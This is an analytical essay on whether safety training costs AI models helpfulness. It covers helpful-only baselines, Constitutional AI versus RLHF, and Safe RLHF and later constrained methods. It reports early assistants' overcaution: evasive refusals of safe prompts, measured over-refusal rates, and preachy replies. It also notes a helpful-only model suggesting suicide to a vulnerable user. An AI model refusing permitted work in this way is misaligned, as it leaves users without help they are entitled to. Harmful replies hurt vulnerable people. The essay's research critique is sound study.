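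Some of the safety work may well have made GPT-4 more helpful. OpenAI used GPT-4 itself as a classifier that rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones. An early version refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later one warned about smoking and then listed some options. But both versions were assistants, and a comparison with the base model can't show whether the safety rewards helped, because the base model had never learned the needless refusals that those rewards corrected.

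*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) offers a closer comparison, between that kind of early assistant and the version OpenAI launched. The launch version completed a few more tasks in a pilot test of autonomous agents. But OpenAI had trained it further for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of safety training either.

### The helpful-only model as a reference

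A better reference is a helpful-only model, which has the same base and the same instruction training but no training to refuse harmful requests. It divides the gap between an aligned model and its untuned parent into two parts:

aligned − untuned = (helpful-only − untuned) + (aligned − helpful-only)

An aligned model's gain over the untuned model combines the effect of instruction training with the effect of safety training. Suppose, with invented helpfulness scores, that the untuned model gets 30, the helpful-only model 80 and the aligned model 76. The aligned model beats the untuned model by 46 points, but instruction training added 50 and safety training took away 4.

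Developers can build helpful-only models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed safety-related queries and refusals from the post-training data, then used a reward model to train the system to answer every query.

Bai and colleagues trained helpful-only models in 2022, and their conclusions depended on the baseline. They reported an alignment bonus for large models when the baseline was untuned models. They reported a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness when they compared models trained for both goals with helpful-only ones. The models trained for both were still very helpful, and much harder to provoke into harmful responses.

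A helpful-only model is an imperfect control. OpenAI's version was trained to answer everything, so a comparison with it may overstate how much safety training reduces compliance. The test should also use legitimate requests, or the helpful-only model will get credit for assisting with crimes. Safety training might also improve helpfulness in a few cases by preventing answers that few people would call helpful. OpenAI's helpful-only model gave misaligned answers to 7% of one set of test questions, in some cases suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

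### When the two kinds of training come together

A reader commenting on *The case for a negative alignment tax* raised the same counterfactual, arguing that the model's capabilities would probably have been as good or better if raters had rewarded only helpful responses and ignored harmlessness. The essay's writers replied that RLHF does far more than teach refusals, and that every major lab uses it because it so clearly improves capabilities. They suggested that, in practice, the safety and capability benefits come from one technique.

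This argument has some merit. People asked to pick the better of two responses will probably consider both usefulness and ethics, as the reader also acknowledged, so separating the two takes extra work. A company that wants to sell an assistant has little reason to sell the untuned model instead. If alignment means acting on the user's intentions, as Ouyang and colleagues used the word, InstructGPT shows that its benefits can far outweigh the resources it requires.

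The reply does not show that training a model to avoid harm adds at least as much helpfulness as it removes. A developer who cared only about usefulness would keep the instruction training and leave out the safety data, as OpenAI did with its helpful-only GPT-4o, rather than release an untuned model. Olmo 3's CoCoNot examples, for instance, form a separate dataset that a developer could omit. Measuring the alignment tax requires knowing whether leaving out such data would raise or lower helpfulness, and a comparison with the untuned model can't show that.

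## Comparisons with early assistants that evaded questions

An assistant that evades sensitive questions has learned to follow instructions, so it is a fairer baseline than an untuned model, though still an easy one to beat. The best-known comparison with such an assistant comes from Anthropic. In April 2022 the company described an RLHF assistant that often evaded questions, and that December it reported that a new method, Constitutional AI, produced a better one. Constitutional AI replaces human judgments about harm with written principles and an AI model's judgments.

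### Why the RLHF assistant evaded questions

The evasiveness came largely from how Anthropic collected its data on harm. Crowdworkers marked the more harmful of two responses, and training treated the other as the better one. Raters had little reason to mark "I can't answer that" as more harmful, and Bai and colleagues thought such an answer was probably enough to earn a very good score. Evasion was also easy to learn because the model only had to recognise a harmful request, whereas helpfulness requires it to do many different tasks well.

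Because the conversation continued from the more harmful response, the data rarely showed a good reply to a harmful message after the first turn. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan. Their data taught the model what to avoid, but not how to respond this way.

Some early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. The assistant's responses to provocative prompts scored near the top of the range in the training data, while its responses to ordinary requests scored well within that range. This suggested that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. Using more ordinary prompts partly fixed the problem. Adjusting the balance between the two kinds of prompt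 could produce a model that avoided sensitive subjects almost entirely or one that nearly always engaged with them, so the evasiveness of any one version depended partly on tuning.

An outside audit suggests that the responses in the data were also poor. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the 42,000 responses that counted as the harmless choice. In only 11.8% of them did the assistant refuse on safety grounds or explain what was wrong with the request. In 44.5% it failed to give a usable answer, for example by writing nonsense or misunderstanding the question. The other 43.7% were harmful, and raters had favoured them only because the alternative was worse. The models of the time seldom wrote well-explained refusals, so raters had few to reward.

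Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three small, older models on this data. After training on the helpfulness data alone, the models refused about 0.1% of the safe prompts in XSTest. With the harmlessness data added, they refused between 16% and 34% of safe prompts and between 44% and 63% of unsafe ones. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of these responses may have expressed confusion instead of caution, though the user got no answer in either case.

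### How Constitutional AI works

Constitutional AI begins with a helpful-only assistant and a short list of written principles. In the first step, critique and revision, the assistant receives a provocative prompt, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and typically gives a harmful answer. The researchers then ask it to identify what is harmful about the answer and to rewrite the answer without the harmful content.

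Each prompt goes through four rounds of critique and revision, each using one of 16 principles chosen at random. Bai and colleagues found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, even though the critiques were often inaccurate. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well.

The next step is supervised training, in which the researchers train a plain pretrained model to imitate the revised answers to 182,831 provocative prompts. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts and a language model generated the rest. To preserve helpfulness, they add the helpful-only assistant's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

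In the third step, an AI model supplies the preference labels. The supervised model writes two responses to each provocative prompt, and another model, usually a plain pretrained one, judges which is better according to a principle. Under one principle, the better response is the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The label is the judge's probability for each response, which might be 80% for one and 20% for the other. In one variant, reasoning step by step before choosing made the judge overconfident, so the researchers kept its probabilities between 40% and 60%.

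The last step is reinforcement learning, which starts from the supervised model. It works as in RLHF, except that the reward model is trained on the AI labels for harmlessness. The labels for helpfulness still come from people.

### The claimed gain

To test the result, crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose between their responses at each turn. Bai and colleagues converted these choices into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the predicted share of comparisons it wins is:

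win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. The researchers rated several checkpoints of each model and plotted harmlessness against helpfulness. They concluded that the Constitutional AI models were "less harmful at a given level of helpfulness" than the RLHF models.

The sample responses show why raters might have preferred the new models. When someone asked for the best career path for a woman, the RLHF assistant said it was unable to respond, while the Constitutional AI model suggested following her interests and named several fields. On other questions, such as what to do about an abusive partner, the two gave similar advice.

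Crowdworkers made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 checkpoints. If they spread these evenly, each checkpoint took part in about 860 helpfulness comparisons and 680 harmlessness comparisons. That is enough to estimate a win rate to within about four percentage points, assuming the comparisons were independent. These comparisons don't measure how much the ratings would change if Anthropic retrained the models.

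Plotting a curve for each method is also better than comparing two single scores. But the points on each curve come from different stages of training rather than different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness. The 52B plot includes only one RLHF model trained for helpfulness alone and one trained for both goals. Since the April work found that this balance strongly affected evasiveness, an RLHF model trained with a different balance might have come closer to the Constitutional AI curve.

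### What the comparison controlled

Anthropic's comparison avoids the most obvious base-model confound. All the main models had 52 billion parameters. The company had improved its pretrained models since April, so Bai and colleagues trained new RLHF models on the improved versions instead of reusing the old assistants. They also used the same hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) and the same set of nearly 1.3 million prompts for every reinforcement learning run. Several other things still differed:

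| | RLHF assistant | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size and pretraining | 52B, improved version | Same |
| Prompts and settings for reinforcement learning | Shared set | Same |
| Source of harmlessness labels | Crowdworkers, from the period that rewarded evasion | AI model following written principles |
| Number of harmlessness labels | About 44,000 in the April data | 182,831 |
| Responses that the labels compare | Mostly from an early Anthropic assistant | From the supervised model trained on revisions |
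| Starting model for reinforcement learning | Plain pretrained model | Supervised model trained on revisions |

The most serious problem is that the comparison changed the behaviour that the labels rewarded as well as their source. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the old human labels had probably caused the RLHF reward model to favour evasion. They wrote the AI judge's principles after they knew about this, and some of those principles asked for thoughtful or helpful responses. Constitutional AI also had about four times as many harmlessness labels.

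The starting model could matter too. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that a model sometimes produces, and the supervised model had already been trained on many polite explanations of why a request was harmful. Raters found the supervised model both more helpful and more harmless than the plain pretrained model from which the RLHF assistant started. But reinforcement learning must also have contributed a good deal, because before that stage the supervised model was less helpful and more harmful than the finished RLHF assistant.

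The instructions to raters had also changed, so that they were now supposed to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Bai and colleagues said this probably lowered the RLHF assistant's harmlessness score. Penalising evasion is reasonable, since users gain little from an unexplained refusal, but the RLHF assistant had been trained to a different standard from the one used to test it.

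### The missing RLHF model

The comparison needed one more model, trained with RLHF on fresh human labels that penalised evasion. With "old RLHF" for the assistant that Anthropic tested and "new RLHF" for this missing one, the total gain splits into two parts:

Constitutional AI − old RLHF = (new RLHF − old RLHF) + (Constitutional AI − new RLHF)

Anthropic measured only the total gain in helpfulness from two changes. The first was to stop rewarding evasion, which a developer could also do by giving human raters better instructions. The second was to use Constitutional AI instead of human labels. To isolate the effect of the labels completely, Anthropic would have to compare against an RLHF model that was trained with those better instructions and started from the supervised model trained on revisions.

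Bai and colleagues had foreseen this experiment in April, when they said they hoped to collect new data in which crowdworkers chose the best possible response to a harmful message. Relabeling the old response pairs might not have been enough, since the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues found few good refusals among them. Raters would have needed better responses to choose from, such as those the supervised model wrote for Constitutional AI.

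The nearest published test is Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), in which Lee, Phatale and colleagues noted that Anthropic had not directly compared human with AI feedback. They trained two copies of a small PaLM 2 model with the same reinforcement learning. The reward models had learned from the same response pairs, labeled by humans for one copy and by an AI for the other. Human evaluators judged 88% of responses from the model trained with AI labels to be harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained with human labels and 64% for the starting model. In a separate experiment on helpfulness, evaluators preferred the model trained with AI labels to the one trained with human labels 52% of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split.

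This is good evidence that AI labels can reduce harm more than Anthropic's 2022 human labels, even without a better starting model or new responses. It doesn't fill the gap, because Lee and colleagues used those same human labels. Their AI judge was also much larger than the model being trained, so some of the gain may have come from the judge's knowledge. Because they trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, the experiment can't show one assistant improving at both.

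AI labels may also work less well for helpfulness than for harm. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that ordinary AI feedback raised a model's win rate in human comparisons but lowered the rate at which people found its responses satisfactory by 4.58%. The AI judge was less accurate on some kinds of task, so the reward model trained on its labels became poor at recognising correct answers. Constitutional AI avoided this risk by keeping human labels for helpfulness.

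### A separate measure of harm

The RLHF assistant's Elo rating for harmlessness fell in the later stages of training. Raters now penalised evasiveness, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the assistant had become more evasive rather than more harmful.

A second measure supports that explanation. In earlier experiments, crowdworkers had tried to provoke a single model and then rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers trained a language model to predict these ratings and used it to score 256 responses to each of 64 provocative prompts. By this measure, the RLHF assistant and the Constitutional AI models became less harmful during training, while the helpful-only assistant became more harmful. Bai and colleagues cautioned that different crowdworkers may have used the scale differently, but that is unlikely to reverse the trend.

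Based on individual responses, *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* describes one of its models as "similarly harmless but significantly less evasive" compared with the RLHF assistants. This suggests that much of the reported gain in harmlessness came from better refusals and more willingness to discuss sensitive subjects. Both are real improvements for users, but the difference in Elo ratings does not measure how much less often the models produced dangerous or offensive content.

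### The argument from cheap relabelling

Anthropic has a reasonable defence for leaving out the model. One stated purpose of Constitutional AI was to let researchers change what they wanted from a model without collecting new human labels each time. If human labels are out of date because they are expensive to replace, their age is part of the problem the method is meant to solve.

Some over-trained Constitutional AI models became too harsh, or answered most provocative prompts by telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage preachy and accusatory responses, and thought the models improved. With human labels, a similar change would have required new instructions and another round of data collection. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

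The defence works for a developer who has only the old labels and can't afford new ones, because the realistic alternative is then the RLHF assistant that Anthropic tested. In that case, the total gain is the right figure. The method removes only part of the need for human labels, though, because it still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

But Bai and colleagues also claimed more broadly that AI labels for harmlessness had performed as well as human labels or better. That claim doesn't depend on cost. A company that already has good human labels, or can pay for them, needs to know how Constitutional AI compares with RLHF that uses such labels, and the 2022 experiment doesn't show this.

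### Replications on open models

Researchers have since tried parts of Constitutional AI on small open models. The following replications compare each trained model with an earlier version of itself, not with an RLHF assistant, so they can show whether the method works on small models but not whether it beats human feedback.

The fullest study is *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025), which applied both the supervised and preference stages of Constitutional AI to Llama 3-8B. The baseline was the same model after ordinary instruction training on a public dataset. Zhang used DPO instead of reinforcement learning with a reward model, and used GPT-4o, a much stronger model, as the judge.

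| | Baseline | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (lower is better) | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first question | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up question | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The result was a trade-off instead of a joint gain. Most of the loss in helpfulness came on follow-up questions. The trained model also sometimes kept repeating its closing pleasantries, which Zhang traced to repeated emojis in the revised answers used for training. Zhang suggested that an 8B model may be too small to learn from its own output in this way.

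Differences in training data, as well as model size, could explain the result. Zhang's supervised and preference stages used only provocative prompts, whereas Anthropic added a large amount of helpfulness data to both stages to keep the model useful. Leaving out that data could easily lower an MT-Bench score, even in a larger model. Testing this would require repeating the experiment on the same Llama model with ordinary prompts added to the training data.

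In *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang instead tested whether cleaner data would help. Zhang used GPT-4o-mini to remove repetition and stray emojis from the revised answers, and later from the response pairs, without changing whether each response refused or complied. Training then ran smoothly, and by the end the model favoured the judge's choice in about 68% of pairs. But Zhang had not yet measured the new model's helpfulness or its resistance to attacks, so it's unclear whether the trade-off improved.

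The blog post *Constitutional AI from Base Models* reports almost no change in a 3B model's safety or helpfulness after the preference stage, but that stage used only 42 pairs of responses.

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested only critique and revision, with no further training. They suppressed the tendency to refuse in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then compared each model's first answer with its revised one on 90 harmful prompts. The two Llama-based models produced far fewer harmful answers after revision. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved much less, often because they failed to identify the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

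This baseline is weak by design. Suppressing refusals let Chacón Menke and Tan separate the effect of self-critique from that of the models' earlier safety training, but it also meant the models started out far more harmful than an ordinary assistant, which left more harm to remove. It lowered Qwen2.5's scores on several tests of knowledge and moral judgment too, which may partly explain that model's poor critiques. The researchers did not measure how helpful the revised answers were, so the reduction in harm could have come with any amount of over-refusal.

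## Constrained training methods tested on Alpaca-7B

Another line of research changes how training balances harm against helpfulness, rather than who judges harm, as Constitutional AI did. The best-known example, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University, 2023), trained a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness below a set limit. It reported large gains in both helpfulness and harmlessness over Alpaca-7B, an open model that gave harmful answers to more than half of the paper's test prompts. Several later papers use the same starting model or the same data.

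### How Safe RLHF works

In ordinary RLHF, raters often choose which of two responses is better overall, so they have to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single choice. Safe RLHF separates the two judgments. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023) describes the labelling procedure and the resulting public dataset. Raters first check each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and mark it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, detailed instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness.

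Dai and colleagues train two models on these judgments. A reward model gives each response a helpfulness score, *R*. A cost model gives it a harm score, *C*, and learns from the safety labels as well as the rankings, so that zero marks the boundary: harmful responses should score above zero and safe ones below. The language model then has to solve a constrained problem:

maximise the average of *R*, while keeping the average of *C* + *d* at or below 0

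The number *d* sets how strict the limit is. It was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, when the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

The Lagrangian method, a standard tool for constrained problems, turns the limit into a penalty. The language model is trained to maximise:

*R* − *λ* × *C*

The Lagrange multiplier, *λ*, is the price of harm, and it changes during training. The researchers keep a running average of the cost, add *d* to get the amount *J* by which the model exceeds the limit, and update the multiplier with a step size *α*:

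ln *λ*(new) = ln *λ*(old) + *α* × *λ*(old) × *J*

The first round began with *λ* = 1 and *α* = 0.01. With these values, one update would raise *λ* to about 1.05 if the average cost were 5, or lower it to about 0.95 if the average cost were −5. Over many updates the penalty grows until the model meets the limit, then shrinks, which gives helpfulness more weight in training again.

Because the limit applies to an average, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers with harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second answer is still harmful. The paper's method, RePO, penalises each harmful answer and gives no credit for extra safety in other answers.

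### The headline gains

Dai and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times, producing the models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. People and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. The last column below applies the Elo formula to each gain.

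| Judge and quality | Beaver-v3's Elo gain over Alpaca-7B | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| People, helpfulness | 363.86 | 89% |
| People, harmlessness | 237.98 | 80% |
| GPT-4, helpfulness | 244.91 | 80% |
| GPT-4, harmlessness | 268.31 | 82% |

These are large improvements, and the two kinds of judge broadly agree. But the comparison measures the combined effect of a training algorithm and a lot of new data. In every round, the researchers generated responses with the latest model, paid crowdworkers to label them, and trained new reward and cost models. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the latest model themselves and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses. They set aside 10% of the prompts from each of these red-teaming phases for the test set, so Beaver-v3, unlike Alpaca-7B, had trained on attacks of the same kind as some of those in the test.

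Alpaca-7B also had little safety training. It is a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples, so almost any training with safety labels should have made it less harmful.

To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers would have to give ordinary RLHF the same three rounds of fresh responses, labels and red-team prompts. Dai and colleagues compared their method with ordinary RLHF only on responses from the first round.

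### Why the researchers chose Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues said they chose Alpaca-7B because it could already act as a chat assistant and was small enough for them to run the full procedure. They also said it gave both harmless and harmful responses to the same prompts, which made improvements easier to see.

The second reason is sound experimental design. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halved rate of harmful responses at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 50 prompts per model if the rate starts at 53%, but about 1,500 if it starts at 3%. Varied responses also help with training, since raters can't teach a model much about harm by comparing two equally safe refusals.

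However, a model chosen because its improvements are easy to see will tend to show larger improvements than most. Vicuna-7B, a safer model of the same size that was also built on LLaMA, already existed. When Ji and colleagues gave four assistants 140 harmful prompts, Vicuna-7B was about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Alpaca-7B and its 13B version did poorly. Repeating the Safe RLHF experiment on Vicuna-7B would have shown how much the method adds to an assistant that ordinary training has already made fairly safe. Dai and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked a large set of high-quality supervised fine-tuning examples, which could have improved both helpfulness and harmlessness, and suggested moving to Llama 2.

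Researchers disagree about which pretrained model Alpaca-7B came from. Dai and colleagues trained the reproduction used in these experiments, and they describe its base as first-generation LLaMA-7B. Peng and colleagues describe the same released model as a fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B. Dai and colleagues are the better authority because they trained the model, and they repeat in their limitations section that they used Llama 1. The difference matters when a later paper compares Beaver-v1 with models built on Llama 2.

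### Comparisons that share a starting model

Ji and colleagues report a fairer test, in which they trained Alpaca-7B in five ways. GPT-4 compared each result with the original model:

| Training method | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Constrained training, cost from the highest of 14 harm classifiers | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Constrained training, cost from the average of the 14 classifiers | 69.43% | 59.07% |
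| RLHF on a single overall preference | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| RLHF on Anthropic's 2022 data | 64.93% | 66.21% |

All five methods beat Alpaca-7B on both measures, so a gain on both over this model is weak evidence for any particular method.

Safe RLHF's lead over those alternatives is much better evidence. It beat RLHF trained on overall preferences by 20.5 points for helpfulness and 13.9 for harmlessness. But the two methods differ in two ways, since Safe RLHF uses both separate labels and a constraint. Separating the labels seems to have had some benefit by itself. Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

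To test the constraint, Dai and colleagues kept the separate reward and cost models but replaced the changing multiplier with a fixed weight, *ν*:

*R* − *ν* × *C*

Alpaca-7B was trained with seven weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 again compared the results with the original model. The three highest weights improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and the two lowest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF still did better.

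Comparing with seven fixed weights is a much stronger test than comparing with one, but the weights were widely spaced. Harmlessness received about 1%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 83%, 91% and 99% of the total weight. Much of the useful range probably lies between 33% and 83%, where the researchers tried only 50% and 67%.

Small changes in this range can have large effects. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a Llama 2 model with a related method called C-DPO. Lowering the penalty from 1 to 0.4 raised the average reward from 2.90 to 4.26 and the average cost from −9.47 to −0.58. Both versions met the cost limit of zero, but the one with the higher penalty did so by a much wider margin. Dai and colleagues used a different model and training method, so their results may have been less sensitive to the penalty, but a finer set of weights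 would have shown whether they were.

Theory also gives a reason to expect a good fixed weight to do well. Liu and colleagues prove strong duality for this kind of problem, which means that the best achievable reward under the constraint equals the best value of the penalised objective at the right *λ*. The Lagrangian method searches for that *λ* automatically. If training reached the true optimum, a fixed weight equal to the final *λ* should produce an equally good model.

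Real training doesn't reach the optimum, so changing the weight during training could still help. Safe RLHF's lead could also come from the gaps between the fixed weights or from tuning. The published training settings are for Safe RLHF and include no separate learning rates for the seven alternatives. Even if a fixed weight could match it, the Lagrangian method would save a developer from training many models to find that weight.

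### A harmlessness gain with no safety objective

An experiment by Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) shows how much of the harmlessness gain can come from training that ignores safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* mainly covers robots and simulated driving, but it includes a preliminary test on language models. The researchers started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and used the Safe RLHF data. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each trained model with the supervised model it started from.

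| Training method | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| RLSF, a method designed for control tasks | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.31 | 1.10 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
| PbCRL, the new method | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

The reward-only model was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and no cost model. It won 60.7% of the harmlessness comparisons, and Safe RLHF won 76.5%, so about two-fifths of Safe RLHF's margin over an even split required no safety objective. On helpfulness, the reward-only model achieved about three-quarters of Safe RLHF's margin.

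Li and colleagues attribute this to a link between helpfulness and harmlessness in language, which they contrast with robotics, where moving faster tends to cause more collisions. Another possible explanation is the low starting point. If the supervised model often gives confused or careless answers, training it to write better ones may make it look safer too. A well-trained assistant would have fewer such answers to fix.

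Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with DPO. When they trained their Llama 2 model for helpfulness alone, its average reward rose from 1.78 to 6.16, but its average cost also rose, from 10.63 to 12.45. They had already tuned that model on BeaverTails, and they scored it with a cost model instead of asking a judge to compare answers. Helpfulness training therefore doesn't reliably make a weak model safer, so each experiment needs its own reward-only model to measure the effect.

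The reward-only result also raises a question about tuning. Adding a constraint shouldn't increase the highest reward a model can earn, because a model trained without the constraint could give the same answers. Yet Safe RLHF earned an average reward of 4.05, compared with 2.78 for reward-only training. The reward-only model may have stopped well short of its best performance, or Safe RLHF may have moved further from the starting model, which the training penalises. In either case, the helpfulness gap between the two models may overstate the benefit of the constraint.

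### Helpfulness scores from harmful prompts

Researchers can also overstate a helpfulness gain by measuring it on the wrong prompts. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) criticised the Safe RLHF evaluation in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* because it scored helpfulness and harmlessness on the same red-team prompts. A polite refusal may be the most useful reply to a request for help with theft, so a judge can reward the same behaviour twice. In early experiments, Wachi and colleagues noticed that Beaver-v2 and a model trained only for safety received higher helpfulness scores than people thought they deserved.

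They therefore measured helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 red-team prompts. Testing helpfulness on ordinary prompts is closer to how people use assistants, since most real requests are harmless.

Results from Ji and colleagues suggest that the problem is real. They observed that the model trained on Anthropic's 2022 data often declined to answer or left out important details. Yet GPT-4 judged it more helpful than Alpaca-7B in 64.93% of comparisons. Either Alpaca-7B's answers were very poor, or the test rewarded avoiding harmful requests, or both.

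When Peng and colleagues scored Beaver-v1 with the Safe RLHF project's own reward model, its helpfulness was 0.71 points lower than Alpaca-7B's. The share of responses that the cost model classified as safe rose from 43.99% to 90.58%. By these measures, one round of Safe RLHF made the model safer but less helpful. Ji and colleagues had found that the first round increased the reward, so the result seems to depend on the prompts or the generation settings. Peng and colleagues did not test Beaver-v3, and Dai and colleagues found that the third round moved responses towards higher reward.

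The choice of judge can hide such a trade-off. Peng and colleagues also had a version of GPT-4 give one overall score that prioritized harmlessness. Beaver-v1 won 50.78% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B and lost only 8.72%. A reader who saw only this result could conclude that Beaver-v1 was better in every way.

### Later methods and their rivals

Later researchers have tried to improve on Safe RLHF, often by replacing reinforcement learning with DPO, which is more stable and takes less compute. C-DPO uses the reward and cost models to relabel pairs of responses according to the current penalty, then trains on the new labels. SACPO trains a model for helpfulness, then for safety. In theory, the order doesn't matter and the final model is the same as one trained for both goals at once.

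The table shows which model each group started from and which rival models it trained itself. A downloaded rival is a finished model that another group released.

| Method and source | Starting model | Training data | Rivals trained for the comparison | Rivals downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO, Liu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B after SFT on BeaverTails | 15,000 BeaverTails entries | DPO | Beaver-v1 |
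| SACPO, Wachi and colleagues | Reproduced Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF, more than 30,000 expert judgments | A merger of two DPO models | Beaver-v1, v2 and v3 |
| RePO, Peng and colleagues | Reproduced Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | None | Beaver-v1, SACPO |
| RePO, second test | Llama-3.2-3B after SFT on Alpaca data | PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | Safe RLHF, SACPO | None |
| PbCRL, Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Safe RLHF data | Reward-only PPO, RLSF, Safe RLHF | None |

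Downloading a competing method's trained model saves money and avoids the risk of reproducing the method badly. This is reasonable if both methods used the same starting model and similar data, as SACPO and Beaver-v1 did. Beaver-v2 and v3 had more and better data, which put SACPO at a disadvantage.

The comparison between C-DPO and Beaver-v1 has a base-model confound. C-DPO started from a Llama 2 model that had undergone SFT on the whole BeaverTails dataset, while Beaver-v1 started from Alpaca-7B, which is based on the first LLaMA. Liu and colleagues reported an average reward of 4.26 for C-DPO and 0.39 for Beaver-v1, and presented this as a much higher reward under the same safety constraint. But the newer base model and the additional SFT could account for some of the difference. Beaver-v1 was also much safer than the constraint required, with an average cost of −11.64 against C-DPO's −0.58,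 so the two models reflect very different trade-offs between reward and safety. The comparison with DPO is cleaner because both methods started from the same supervised model. C-DPO's reward was 1.90 points lower than DPO's, and its cost was about 13 points lower.

Training the rivals again doesn't guarantee a fair test either. In their second experiment, Peng and colleagues trained Safe RLHF and SACPO on the same Llama-3.2-3B model as RePO:

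| Llama-3.2-3B version | Change in reward | Average cost | Share of responses scored safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | – | 7.51 | 41.59% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% |

RePO was the safest and roughly preserved helpfulness. SACPO gained the most reward but missed the safety limit of zero by a wide margin, which suggests that its safety penalty was too weak for this model. Peng and colleagues had copied SACPO's settings from the original work, in which Wachi and colleagues tried a wide range of penalties on Alpaca-7B. A similar search on Llama-3.2-3B might have found a much better balance between reward and safety.

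The RePO paper also treated the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of RePO's one distinctive feature, the separate penalty for each harmful answer. But in this experiment RePO's learning rate was two and a half times Safe RLHF's, and RePO had extra settings that scaled the reward and cost. Those differences could account for some of RePO's lead.

SafeDPO is a simpler successor that changes both the data and the objective. Each response in its training pairs is labelled safe or unsafe (*Suan*, 2026). When the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them so that training favours the safe one (*BSO*, 2026). It also adds a margin to the objective that pushes the two responses further apart. Comparing SafeDPO with DPO trained on the original pairs therefore measures the combined effect of both changes. Testing whether the margin helps would require training ordinary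 DPO on the swapped pairs.

### When the starting model is already safe

A newer pretrained model is not necessarily a safer starting point. After SFT on the Alpaca examples, 41.59% of Llama-3.2-3B's responses were safe according to the cost model, slightly fewer than for the original Alpaca-7B. The Llama 3.2 experiments therefore show that these methods work on more recent models, but not how much they would improve a modern assistant.

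There would be much less harm to remove. Olmo 3's 7B model had a harm rate of 3.0% after ordinary SFT. Even allowing for different test prompts, no method could cut a rate that low by the 50 points that separate Alpaca-7B from Beaver-v3. Most further improvement would have to come from better refusals, fewer needless refusals, or more useful answers to ordinary requests.

The Lagrangian method may also have little effect on a model that already meets the cost limit, because the multiplier falls and training becomes more like ordinary training for helpfulness. Peng and colleagues tested this on prompts where Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, even though nearly half of its responses were harmful. Safe RLHF did not make the model safer on these prompts, while RePO continued to reduce the number of harmful responses. A developer could set a stricter limit, as Dai and colleagues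 did after their first round, but would then need to check how much this reduced helpfulness.

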